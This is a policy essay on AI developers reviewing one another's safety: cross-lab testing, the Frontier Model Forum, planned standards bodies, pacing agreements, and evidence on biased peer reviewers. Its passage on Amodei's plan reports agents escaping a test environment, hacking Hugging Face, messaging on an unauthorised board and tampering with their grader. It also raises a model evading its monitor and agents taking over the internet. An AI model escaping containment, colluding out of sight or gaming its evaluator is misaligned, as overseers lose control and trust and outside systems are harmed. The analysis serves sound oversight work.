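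The companies drew somewhat different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought standard software would make them easier. Anthropic thought direct coordination took a lot of work and expected it to remain a small part of its safety testing. It preferred to publish its test materials so that anyone could use them. Published tests reach more developers, but each developer can decide whether to run them and whether to report the results.

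### When a rival controls the access

A commercial dispute soon arose between the cooperating companies. On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before publication, Anthropic announced it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while testing GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

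The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called such testing "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision to restrict its access to Claude was disappointing. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The complaint was about product development, and both companies still published their safety results four weeks later, so the episode does not show that Anthropic punished a reviewer for its findings. But it does show how little protection a reviewer would have. Peer reviewers and competitors preparing a launch both compare a rival's model with their own on safety, and Anthropic itself decided which kind of use to allow. Its promise to keep safety evaluations going was welcome, but a developer that disliked a report could interpret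 a similar promise narrowly.

A permanent scheme would need a contract that sets out what reviewers may do and for how long. Someone other than the reviewed developer would also have to decide whether a reviewer had broken the terms.

### The second testing deal

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated a contract to test each other's AI models in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September. A summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, describes a legally binding agreement that the companies and their lawyers worked on earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have kept none of the other's data.

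Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that negotiations were still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an investment column that relied on a podcast's summary, reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. According to SBS, a person who knew about the talks was unsure whether the companies had completed the agreement before OpenAI's security incident that July, and both companies declined to comment. As of early December 2026, there is apparently no public record of a signed deal or of a second completed exercise between rival developers.

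Even if the companies had signed the agreement, it would have missed some of the most dangerous systems. It excluded unreleased models, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. In the July incident, an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days hacking into the systems of OpenAI and other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Reviewers would not have tested that agent under the agreement.

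The ban on keeping data would make it harder for a company to train a cheap imitation of a rival's model on that model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Ehsan thinks the fear of distillation is a quiet obstacle to testing between rivals. But a reviewer that deletes every conversation has little evidence left if the reviewed developer disputes its findings. A neutral third party could hold the records instead.

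Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, has proposed a more ambitious version. In July 2026 he suggested that leading AI companies talk about safety every few weeks and review each other's models before release, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he added that developers should give competitors early API access so that they could run their own tests and warn the public about faults the developer had left unfixed, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and three or four Chinese companies to take part. Musk said xAI's rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

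Testing before release would be far more useful than the 2025 arrangement, because the developer could still fix the model or hold it back. Musk also expects legal liability to push companies to act on the warnings, since a company that ignored one would be in a bad position if someone sued. Ehsan points out that the risk of lawsuits also discourages companies from joining, because a developer that invites a rival's tests may end up with a written record of known dangers that it wouldn't have if it stayed out. This could explain why a company might leave a voluntary deal, but nobody has shown that it explains what happened between Anthropic and OpenAI.

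Other forms of cooperation have continued. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But OpenAI has turned to outside assessors to inspect its unreleased models closely, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November.

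### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers exchange safety information more regularly through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement covering three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses in models or their safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
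- Threats: attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon or by letting a model act autonomously.

Only Forum members could take part at first. Before the agreement, the Forum tried out the idea by alerting researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

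Members have since shared information on all three subjects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The material included collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. It keeps the exchanges confidential, partly to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

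The update does not give the number of warnings sent, name the companies that sent them, or describe any fault fixed as a result. The Forum reports that the sharing has helped members improve their safety and security. That is plausible, because a developer that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can test it on its own model the same day, but outsiders cannot measure how much the sharing has helped.

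Sharing falls well short of review because the sender chooses what to send. Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model can evade the system that monitors it. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can tell the other members, wait until it has a fix, or say nothing. A reviewer would ask for the monitoring tests and might notice that some were missing. The reviewer would then judge the results against agreed criteria, recommend a change, and later check whether the developer had made it. The Forum's agreement doesn't provide for any of these steps.

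In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished its information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company typically must notify a regulator within a set time after something goes wrong.

Sharing works best where the companies' interests already align. *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (The Star, April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models through distillation. Each company loses money if the copying succeeds and gives away little by warning the others. A company has much more to lose by admitting that its own safeguards have failed, and it has little reason to do so when sharing is voluntary.

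## Joint safety bodies founded or planned by AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs the information-sharing agreement, admits members, publishes guidance and pays for research. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for stronger coordination, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a second body. The table compares the Forum with the two most detailed plans. None of the three has members take turns reviewing one another.

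| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Operating | Proposal only | Planned |
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | None yet | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Who pays | Industry | Developers | Not announced |
| Board | Six employees of member companies | Mostly independent members | Not announced |
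| Who may join | Companies that build or widely deploy frontier models and meet two other criteria | Frontier developers, by choice at first | Undecided |
| What it examines | An applicant's safety record | Models, up to 30 days before release | Possibly models; also the fitness of auditors |
| Do members judge each other? | Not after admission | No, independent experts do the testing | Not in the reported plan |

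### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three criteria a company must meet to join the Forum. It must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which it can demonstrate with documents, its safety review processes, and its research and testing. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the Forum.

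The Forum comes closest to reviewing a company when it considers an applicant's safety record, but that record only covers what the company did before joining. The annual report gives no minimum standard for a good record and describes no later check on members, so a company could apparently weaken its safety framework after joining and remain a member.

The Forum would also struggle to judge a member fairly. Its board has one person each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no outside directors. Most of the directors work on policy or public affairs. OpenAI's, for example, is its head of national security policy. If someone complained to the board that Anthropic had broken its own framework, one Anthropic employee and five employees of other AI companies would hear the complaint.

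The Forum also has little money for inspections. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Anthropic, a Forum member, is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative. If that figure is right, Anthropic is spending an average of $200 million a year on one outside evaluator, more than 60 times the Forum's annual revenue.

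The Forum's staff and working groups study problems that all members face, rather than examining the members themselves. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private. Two months later it described an emerging industry consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need further testing or stronger safeguards. It has also published technical reports on testing, safeguards and third-party assessment.

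A mutual review scheme could use much of this work. The disclosure levels, for example, would help settle what a reviewer from a rival company may see. But the Forum's annual report mentions no duty to follow the guidance it publishes.

The Forum also helps outsiders build tests. In late 2023, its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund to support research. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant supported the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in building a test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Many of the test's 322 questions include original photographs and microscope images. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all get the questions, so others can challenge the score a developer reports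 for its own model.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum's directors all work for developers, and it now manages grants to people who design tests of those developers' models. Nothing suggests that the Forum has misused this position, but a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason not to embarrass the people awarding it.

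### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, while he was running Google's AI efforts, Demis Hassabis proposed a body that could eventually keep a model off the market. He gave up that role in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Developers would pay for the body, and the federal government would oversee it. TechCentral reported that independent members would hold a majority on the board. Independent experts, not the staff of rival developers, would assess the models. Hassabis left the legal form open, suggesting either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026).

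Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, they might have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. The voluntary phase would let the testers learn which tests work before a failed test could block a launch. The body would also be least independent in practice during this phase, because a developer that disliked its findings could stop submitting models and perhaps stop paying. Compulsory fees would help with this problem, which an independent board does not solve.

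Hassabis's plan gives testers at most 30 days, which is not long. Anthropic and OpenAI needed about that much time to test each other's models in 2025, even though the models were finished and the companies used existing tests. If testers had two weeks and found a serious flaw on the tenth day, the developer would have four days to retrain and retest the model without delaying the launch. It would probably either postpone the launch or add a quick filter and argue that the filter was enough. The body would therefore need a rule for extending the deadline.

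A more basic weakness is that the tests would come just before release, when a model may already have been running inside the company for months. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of its agents during internal testing, before the main model involved was publicly available. A body that saw models only in the last month before launch would have been too late to prevent this.

### Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown

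That incident was one of two reasons Dario Amodei gave for a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

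He argues that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
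3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step requires rivals to coordinate. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a joint limit would give all of them time for safety research without any of them losing their place in the market. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis had endorsed versions of the idea.

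Under Amodei's plan, though, competitors would help write the limits, but the evaluators from the first step, not the competitors, would check whether each company kept to them. These evaluators would also report incidents and help assess both how a company trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

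This division of labour makes sense because rivals are better suited to criticising a rule than to checking whether a competitor obeys it. Evaluators inside the company could also have investigated a test like the one in July while it was running, if their access covered it.

The plan depends on developers' consent, and Amodei does not expect everyone to give it. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow down, because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. The magazine responds that the result would be a cartel that protects established companies.

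By November, Amodei had moved further towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law built on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. It describes the second step as democratic governments and industry working together, whereas in September he had written of companies coordinating with each other. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, so the first step was under way at at least one company.

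OpenAI and Anthropic have started to discuss limits in public. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and so falls as models improve. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures over several years, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that developers rarely share such data and says he is eager to work on common measures.

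Kaplan also lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. He points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable in that stage. A competitor is well placed to notice such a gap because its own staff train models in the same two stages. Neither man needed access to the other company's models for this exchange.

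No joint body was involved, and each developer would adopt the limits by itself. Someone would still have to check the reported losses, because a model's loss depends on the text it predicts. Two companies that used different texts could report the same loss for models of different ability.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported the body's tentative name and the plan to proceed without government oversight.

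The companies had first wanted the government involved. The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order for it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's report. The effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Stan writes that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, since officials may have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

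In the reported plan, the Authority would have four functions:

- It would support third-party testing of models before release.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would define how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily.
- It would certify auditing organisations and individual auditors.

Of these, the work on existing commitments would do most to make reviews possible. Prothom Alo describes it as turning the three companies' promises into specific, testable criteria. For example, if the Authority defined a pause as cutting off outside access within a fixed number of hours, an auditor could check the company's records against that definition.

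Certifying auditors carries more risk, because three developers would be founding the organisation that decides who is qualified to audit them. An auditor that had written a damaging report about one of the founders might reasonably worry that its certificate would not be renewed. Whether that worry was justified would depend largely on who sat on the board, which the companies have not announced.

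The names under discussion for senior posts suggest that the companies want people with standing in both parties. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. Prothom Alo reports that the three companies have contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar about the chief executive post. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some candidates may have dropped out of consideration.

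Two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, have deeper technical experience. Barnes founded METR, and Christiano advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both would need clear rules on conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he should have no part in decisions about OpenAI. METR tests the founding developers' models, and as an adviser Barnes could help write the standards for that testing.

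#### What the founders had not decided

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. Some members wanted more tests than the government's Center runs now, because they doubted the Center had the resources to test the most complex systems. But the group had not worked out how the Authority and the Center would divide the work. If both tested the same model with different methods, a developer could publicise whichever result it preferred. If the Authority left testing to others, it would need less money and learn fewer secrets, but it would rely on evaluators whose access the developers control.

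Membership was also undecided, as was the definition of a frontier model. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, a technical job with commercial consequences. A low threshold would bring in smaller developers that can barely afford the tests, while a high one might cover only the founders and leave out a fast-improving competitor. The companies setting the threshold would know which of their own and their rivals' models it covered.

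Stan notes that the plan also leaves the Authority's enforcement powers unclear. Without such powers, the Authority could publish better standards than the Forum's, but a founder that ignored them would face only embarrassment. According to 李, one person who had been involved with the Forum was sceptical of the whole approach, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation that does not necessarily solve the problem.

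#### Its status in December 2026

The founders hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 5 December, none of the three appears to have announced a launch.

The White House accord of 29 September has made the delay more awkward, because its signatories promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, probably before the Authority can certify any. The accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and it sets no penalties. The companies will therefore probably choose their first auditors and negotiate the terms themselves. If the Authority later set stricter requirements, it would have to persuade its founders to change contracts they had just signed.

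The accord could also produce a rival set of standards. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, and they include Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, none of which helped found the Authority. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would monitor models for unexpected access to other systems. Donald Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If its members are independent and see the auditors' reports, the committee could do some of what the companies once wanted from a joint regulator. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that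 the committee will mostly have to rely on persuasion.

### Who has stayed outside

Meta is the most important developer outside the Authority. The founders do not expect to include it in the first round of evaluations, although its models could come under the standards if they reach the capability threshold. Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, has signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement, and has accepted internal and external audits under the accord, so it does not object to all cooperation. Zuckerberg's opposition to the draft executive order suggests that Meta objects specifically to new rules backed by the government. The Authority has no government oversight, so that objection would not explain why Meta has stayed out, but a company has little reason to join a body whose standards three of its competitors are writing.

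Nvidia's Huang likewise opposed the proposed regulator but signed the accord. An Nvidia executive also attended the launch on 4 December of the Dumfries House Principles, industry-backed guidelines presented by King Charles III. The National reports that the principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harm but are not meant to shape future regulation. Nvidia sells the chips on which other companies train their models, so a coordinated slowdown could reduce its sales. Huang therefore has a commercial reason to prefer principles to limits, whatever he thinks of the safety arguments.

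Musk has argued more openly than any other head of a frontier developer for rivals to test each other's models, and he endorsed a version of Amodei's plan. Yet xAI has no seat on the Forum's board and is not one of the Authority's founders. Either body would gain a willing reviewer by admitting xAI, but it would also have to decide what to do about the company's safety record, since xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised in its framework. The Forum's criteria could be an obstacle to xAI's application.

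Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is not a founder of the Authority either, and it is unclear whether it declined or was not invited. The Open Secure AI Alliance is a separate group with its own guidelines. If these differ from the Authority's standards, an auditor will have to find out which set a developer has accepted before judging its compliance.

Many developers of open-source models would also be missing from the Authority's first evaluations. 李 reports a fear within the industry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry and leave these developers with little say over the standards. They have a good case for a seat, because the rules may eventually apply to them and a test that a large company can easily afford might be a serious expense for a small one. Safety is also a strong reason to include them. A company can switch off a flawed model that it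 runs on its own servers, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model after releasing its weights, so testing before release matters most for these models.

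## How a reviewer's own interests affect its findings

If AI developers review each other, each will sometimes have a reason to report something other than what it found. A reviewer may go easy on a competitor in the hope of an easy review in return (reciprocal leniency), or exaggerate a rival's faults to win its customers. It may want a low standard for the whole industry because its own practices don't meet a higher one. It may also own part of the company it is reviewing. A reviewer can have several of these motives at once, and they can conflict. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and is also one of its largest shareholders.

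### Going easy in the hope of an easy review

Suppose OpenAI's staff review how Anthropic handled the four cases in which its models got into outside systems, and conclude that Anthropic took too long to warn one of the organisations affected. If Anthropic's staff are due to examine OpenAI's July incident next, OpenAI has a reason to omit that finding. The companies don't need to discuss a deal, because each can guess what the other would prefer.

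A small model shows how this temptation depends on the size of the body. Its numbers are assumptions for illustration, not estimates.

A body has $n$ members, and it picks each member's reviewer at random from the other $n-1$. A reviewer has found a real fault. Reporting it would bring the reviewer a benefit $b$, such as a reputation for honesty or a lower risk of an accident that discredits the whole industry. But the reviewed developer may later draw the job of reviewing the reviewer, which happens with probability $1/(n-1)$. If it does, it retaliates with probability $r$ and causes a loss $L$. The loss lies in the future, so the reviewer multiplies it by a discount factor $d$ between 0 and 1. Reporting the fault pays if

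$$b > \frac{d \cdot r \cdot L}{n-1}$$

Let $b=2$, $d=0.9$, $r=0.5$ and $L=10$. With two members, the expected loss from retaliation is 4.5, more than the benefit of honest reporting, so the reviewer keeps quiet. With three members the loss is 2.25, still slightly more than the benefit. With four it falls to 1.5, and the reviewer does better by reporting honestly. On these numbers, the three founders of the planned Standards Authority would need a fourth member to make honest reporting worthwhile if they reviewed only each other.

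If a fault were serious enough that reporting it was worth 5 to the reviewer, perhaps because it could cause a disaster that brings harsh new laws, the reviewer would report it even in a body of two. Reciprocal leniency should therefore mainly hide moderately important faults. The loss $L$ also differs between members, because a hostile reviewer has more to find at a developer with a poor safety record, so the developers with the worst records may be the most lenient reviewers.

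The model allows a developer to retaliate only once, in the next round of reviews, which is optimistic. If the developer held a grudge forever, the reviewer would face the same risk in every later round. The sum $d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots = d/(1-d)$ would then replace the discount factor $d$. With $d = 0.9$, that sum is 9.

| Members | Expected cost if revenge is possible in one round | Expected cost if the grudge never ends |
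|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 1.96 |

If a grudge is permanent and the benefit is 2, a reviewer gains from honesty only in a body of at least 24 members. METR counted 12 published safety frameworks in December 2025, half that number.

The reviewed developer's allies can also deter criticism. If two other members would retaliate on its behalf, the reviewer's expected loss triples, from 0.75 to 2.25 in a body of seven, and the reviewer again stays silent. Members can also exchange favours without reviewing each other directly. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of research on contests whose competitors judge each other, describes rings of academic reviewers. In a ring of three, the first researcher praises the second, the second praises the third, and the third praises the first.

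#### Fear of revenge also restrains false reports

A larger body makes honest criticism more worthwhile, but it does the same for dishonest criticism. A reviewer might invent a fault, for example to delay a rival's launch, and fear of retaliation discourages that as well. If the false report would also be worth 2 to the reviewer, the calculation is the same, so the reviewer stays silent in a body of two or three members and lies in a body of four or more.

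Suppose instead that the lie is worth only 1. Its expected loss is 1.5 with four members, 1.125 with five and 0.9 with six. Bodies of four or five would then get only honest reports, while a body of six would also get false ones. In practice, nobody knows these numbers, so nobody could choose the ideal size. To discourage only false reports, a body has to treat them differently from honest ones, for instance by having its secretariat check the evidence.

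### Evidence from the UN's human rights reviews

Governments have left a large public record of how they review friendly states. In the Universal Periodic Review, all 193 UN member states examine each other's human rights records. Each state first presents a report on itself. Other governments then have 140 minutes in total to comment and recommend improvements, and the state must declare which recommendations it accepts. It has about four and a half years to act on them before its next review.

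In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. They scored the severity of each from 1 to 3, using labels from the non-profit UPR Info. Praise and requests for minimal change score 1, general encouragement to act scores 2, and demands that the state change its behaviour score 3. States accepted 96% of recommendations scored 1 but 56% of those scored 3.

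Terman and Voeten measured how close two governments were by comparing their votes in the UN General Assembly. Their statistical model accounted for countries that are always severe reviewers and countries that always attract severe comments. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness lowered the average severity of a reviewer's recommendations by 0.13 points, equivalent to softening about one recommendation in eight by one level. Formal military allies were softer by a further 0.04 points, and countries that bought arms from the reviewed state by about 0.08. Aid donors also went easier on countries that received a large share of their aid.

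These averages are modest, but individual reviews could be very lenient. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, over 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, an aid donor, called it a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided torture and free expression as topics.

Terman and Voeten measured how much a recommendation demanded, not whether the country deserved it. Their averages therefore do not show whether friends were too kind or opponents too harsh, since either bias would produce the same pattern. But a state's treatment clearly depended partly on who was reviewing it.

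They also tested reciprocal leniency fairly directly. If reviewers mainly feared revenge, states facing their own review in the same year should have been gentler than usual. The UN decides the order of reviews by lot, so the comparison is fair. These states spoke more often, but their severity differed by 0.01 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

This is evidence against the model, though the UN's procedure differs from the one in the model. Any government can speak at any review, so having 193 members does not reduce a criticised state's chance to retaliate. But one hostile comment among dozens does little damage, while an AI developer acting as one of two examiners could do much more. The test would also miss some reciprocity, because states under review ask friendly states to fill the limited speaking time, often on the understanding that they will return the favour.

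Weak evidence suggests that members with poor records make lenient reviewers. States with better records on torture, killings and similar abuses than the country under review made somewhat more severe recommendations, but this may simply be because they care more about human rights.

An advantage of friendly reviewers was that states listened to them more. A state was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when the reviewer was closer to it by one standard deviation, even after Terman and Voeten allowed for the recommendation's subject and severity. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. They argue that a government can dismiss an enemy's criticism as politics, but knows that a friend takes a risk by criticising it. Military allies did sometimes take that risk, making 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity.

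Getting a recommendation accepted also has some value. Within two and a half years, states had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted and 19% of the others, according to a UPR Info count cited by Terman and Voeten. States presumably find it easier to accept what they already plan to do, which would explain part of the gap.

The UN's experience suggests that business relationships between AI developers need at least as much scrutiny as the schedule of reviews. A company reviewing a member that rents it computers is in a similar position to a government reviewing a country that sells it weapons.

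### Marking down a rival

American developers' warnings about Chinese models show how hard it is to separate hostility from honest concern. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models also undercut the American companies on price. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found the timing of calls to slow AI development suspicious, but she believes the companies are worried about both safety and sales. Other people have their own reason for concern, because users can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

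If OpenAI reviewed a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and called it unsafe, the finding could serve OpenAI's interests and still be correct. OpenAI's motive would be a good reason to check the evidence, but not to reject the finding.

A laboratory experiment gives clearer evidence that competition can make reviewers unfair. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested how people judged each other's pictures under different reward systems. Balietti describes the design in an article for The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. Each participant also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them. High-scoring pictures went on display and earned money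 for their creators.

In one version, every displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the successful artists split the reward, so each extra winner reduced the others' share. A reviewer who had submitted to the same exhibition as the artist therefore had a reason to reject that artist's picture.

Many reviewers gave direct competitors lower scores than they gave other people. Olckers and Walsh note that reviewers scored both groups about the same when the reward was fixed and the number of winners was unlimited. Competition also made reviewers disagree more with each other. To check the quality of the decisions, Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from outsiders and found that competition led reviewers to reject more good pictures. However, people also produced more varied and innovative work when they competed.

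Sharing a market therefore makes a reviewer hostile only if it gains from the other developer's failure. A safety standard that any number of developers can pass resembles the fixed reward, whereas a decision about which of two models may go on sale first resembles the divided one. Rankings are especially risky. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) points out that when average scores determine the ranking, every reviewer benefits from giving the lowest score to everything it reviews, however good its own work is.

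The size of the prize also matters. *Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021), a follow-up with 171 participants, compared two markets. One had three identical exhibitions, each with two prizes of 250 tokens. The other had a top exhibition with a single prize of 500 tokens, a middle one with two of 250, and a bottom one with four of 125. A review counted as strategic if it gave a direct competitor less than 0.5 out of 10. Such reviews were about equally common in both markets, but in the tiered one they clustered at the top exhibition. Participants also rated that exhibition's reviews as by far the least fair.

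AI developers might review most of their competitors' models fairly but be hostile to a flagship that threatens their own. Anthropic and OpenAI were fair when they tested each other's models in 2025, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat such a flagship, because no launch depended on the results.

#### Where a hostile reviewer would leave its mark

People who want to hurt a competitor tend to do it where they are least likely to get caught. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which participants prepared letters for posting, then counted the letters each of their peers had finished and rated the quality of the work. When these reports decided who got a bonus, participants undercounted competitors' letters, but they relied more on lowering the quality ratings, which are harder to prove wrong than a count.

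A hostile AI reviewer would probably report a rival's test scores accurately but call its safeguards inadequate. Ratings of how well a safety framework works in practice therefore need closer scrutiny than simple checks, such as whether the framework names the person who can order a pause.

Bias can also depend on which members compete directly. In Huang and colleagues' study of 432 employees, which Olckers and Walsh also describe, workers marked down colleagues eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of those who weren't. A developer that makes most of its money from programming tools might judge another company's coding model harshly and its video generator generously.

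The experiments with pictures and letters involved small sums and people with no professional reputation to protect. In the picture games, reviewers were also anonymous and did not need to fear revenge. An engineer who signs a report on a competitor has more to lose from an obvious smear. But the incentive to be unfair is also much stronger, since delaying a rival's model by a few weeks could be worth a great deal to the engineer's employer.

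### A shared interest in a low standard

Even reviewers who don't fear or resent each other may agree to overlook a weakness they share. For example, most safety frameworks are vague about when to pause a deployment. A developer that criticises a competitor for this may be asked why it hasn't fixed its own rule, so it is easier for everyone to call the gap normal.

Enlarging the body reduces the fear of retaliation in the model but does little about this problem, because most new members would probably have the same gaps. The reviewers might also agree closely with each other, and outsiders could easily mistake that agreement for a sign of accuracy.

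Some frameworks strengthen the shared interest by tying a company's precautions to those of its competitors. In October 2025, GovAI found explicit or implied links of this kind in six frameworks. The six rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. The argument is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company adds little danger by offering similar help.

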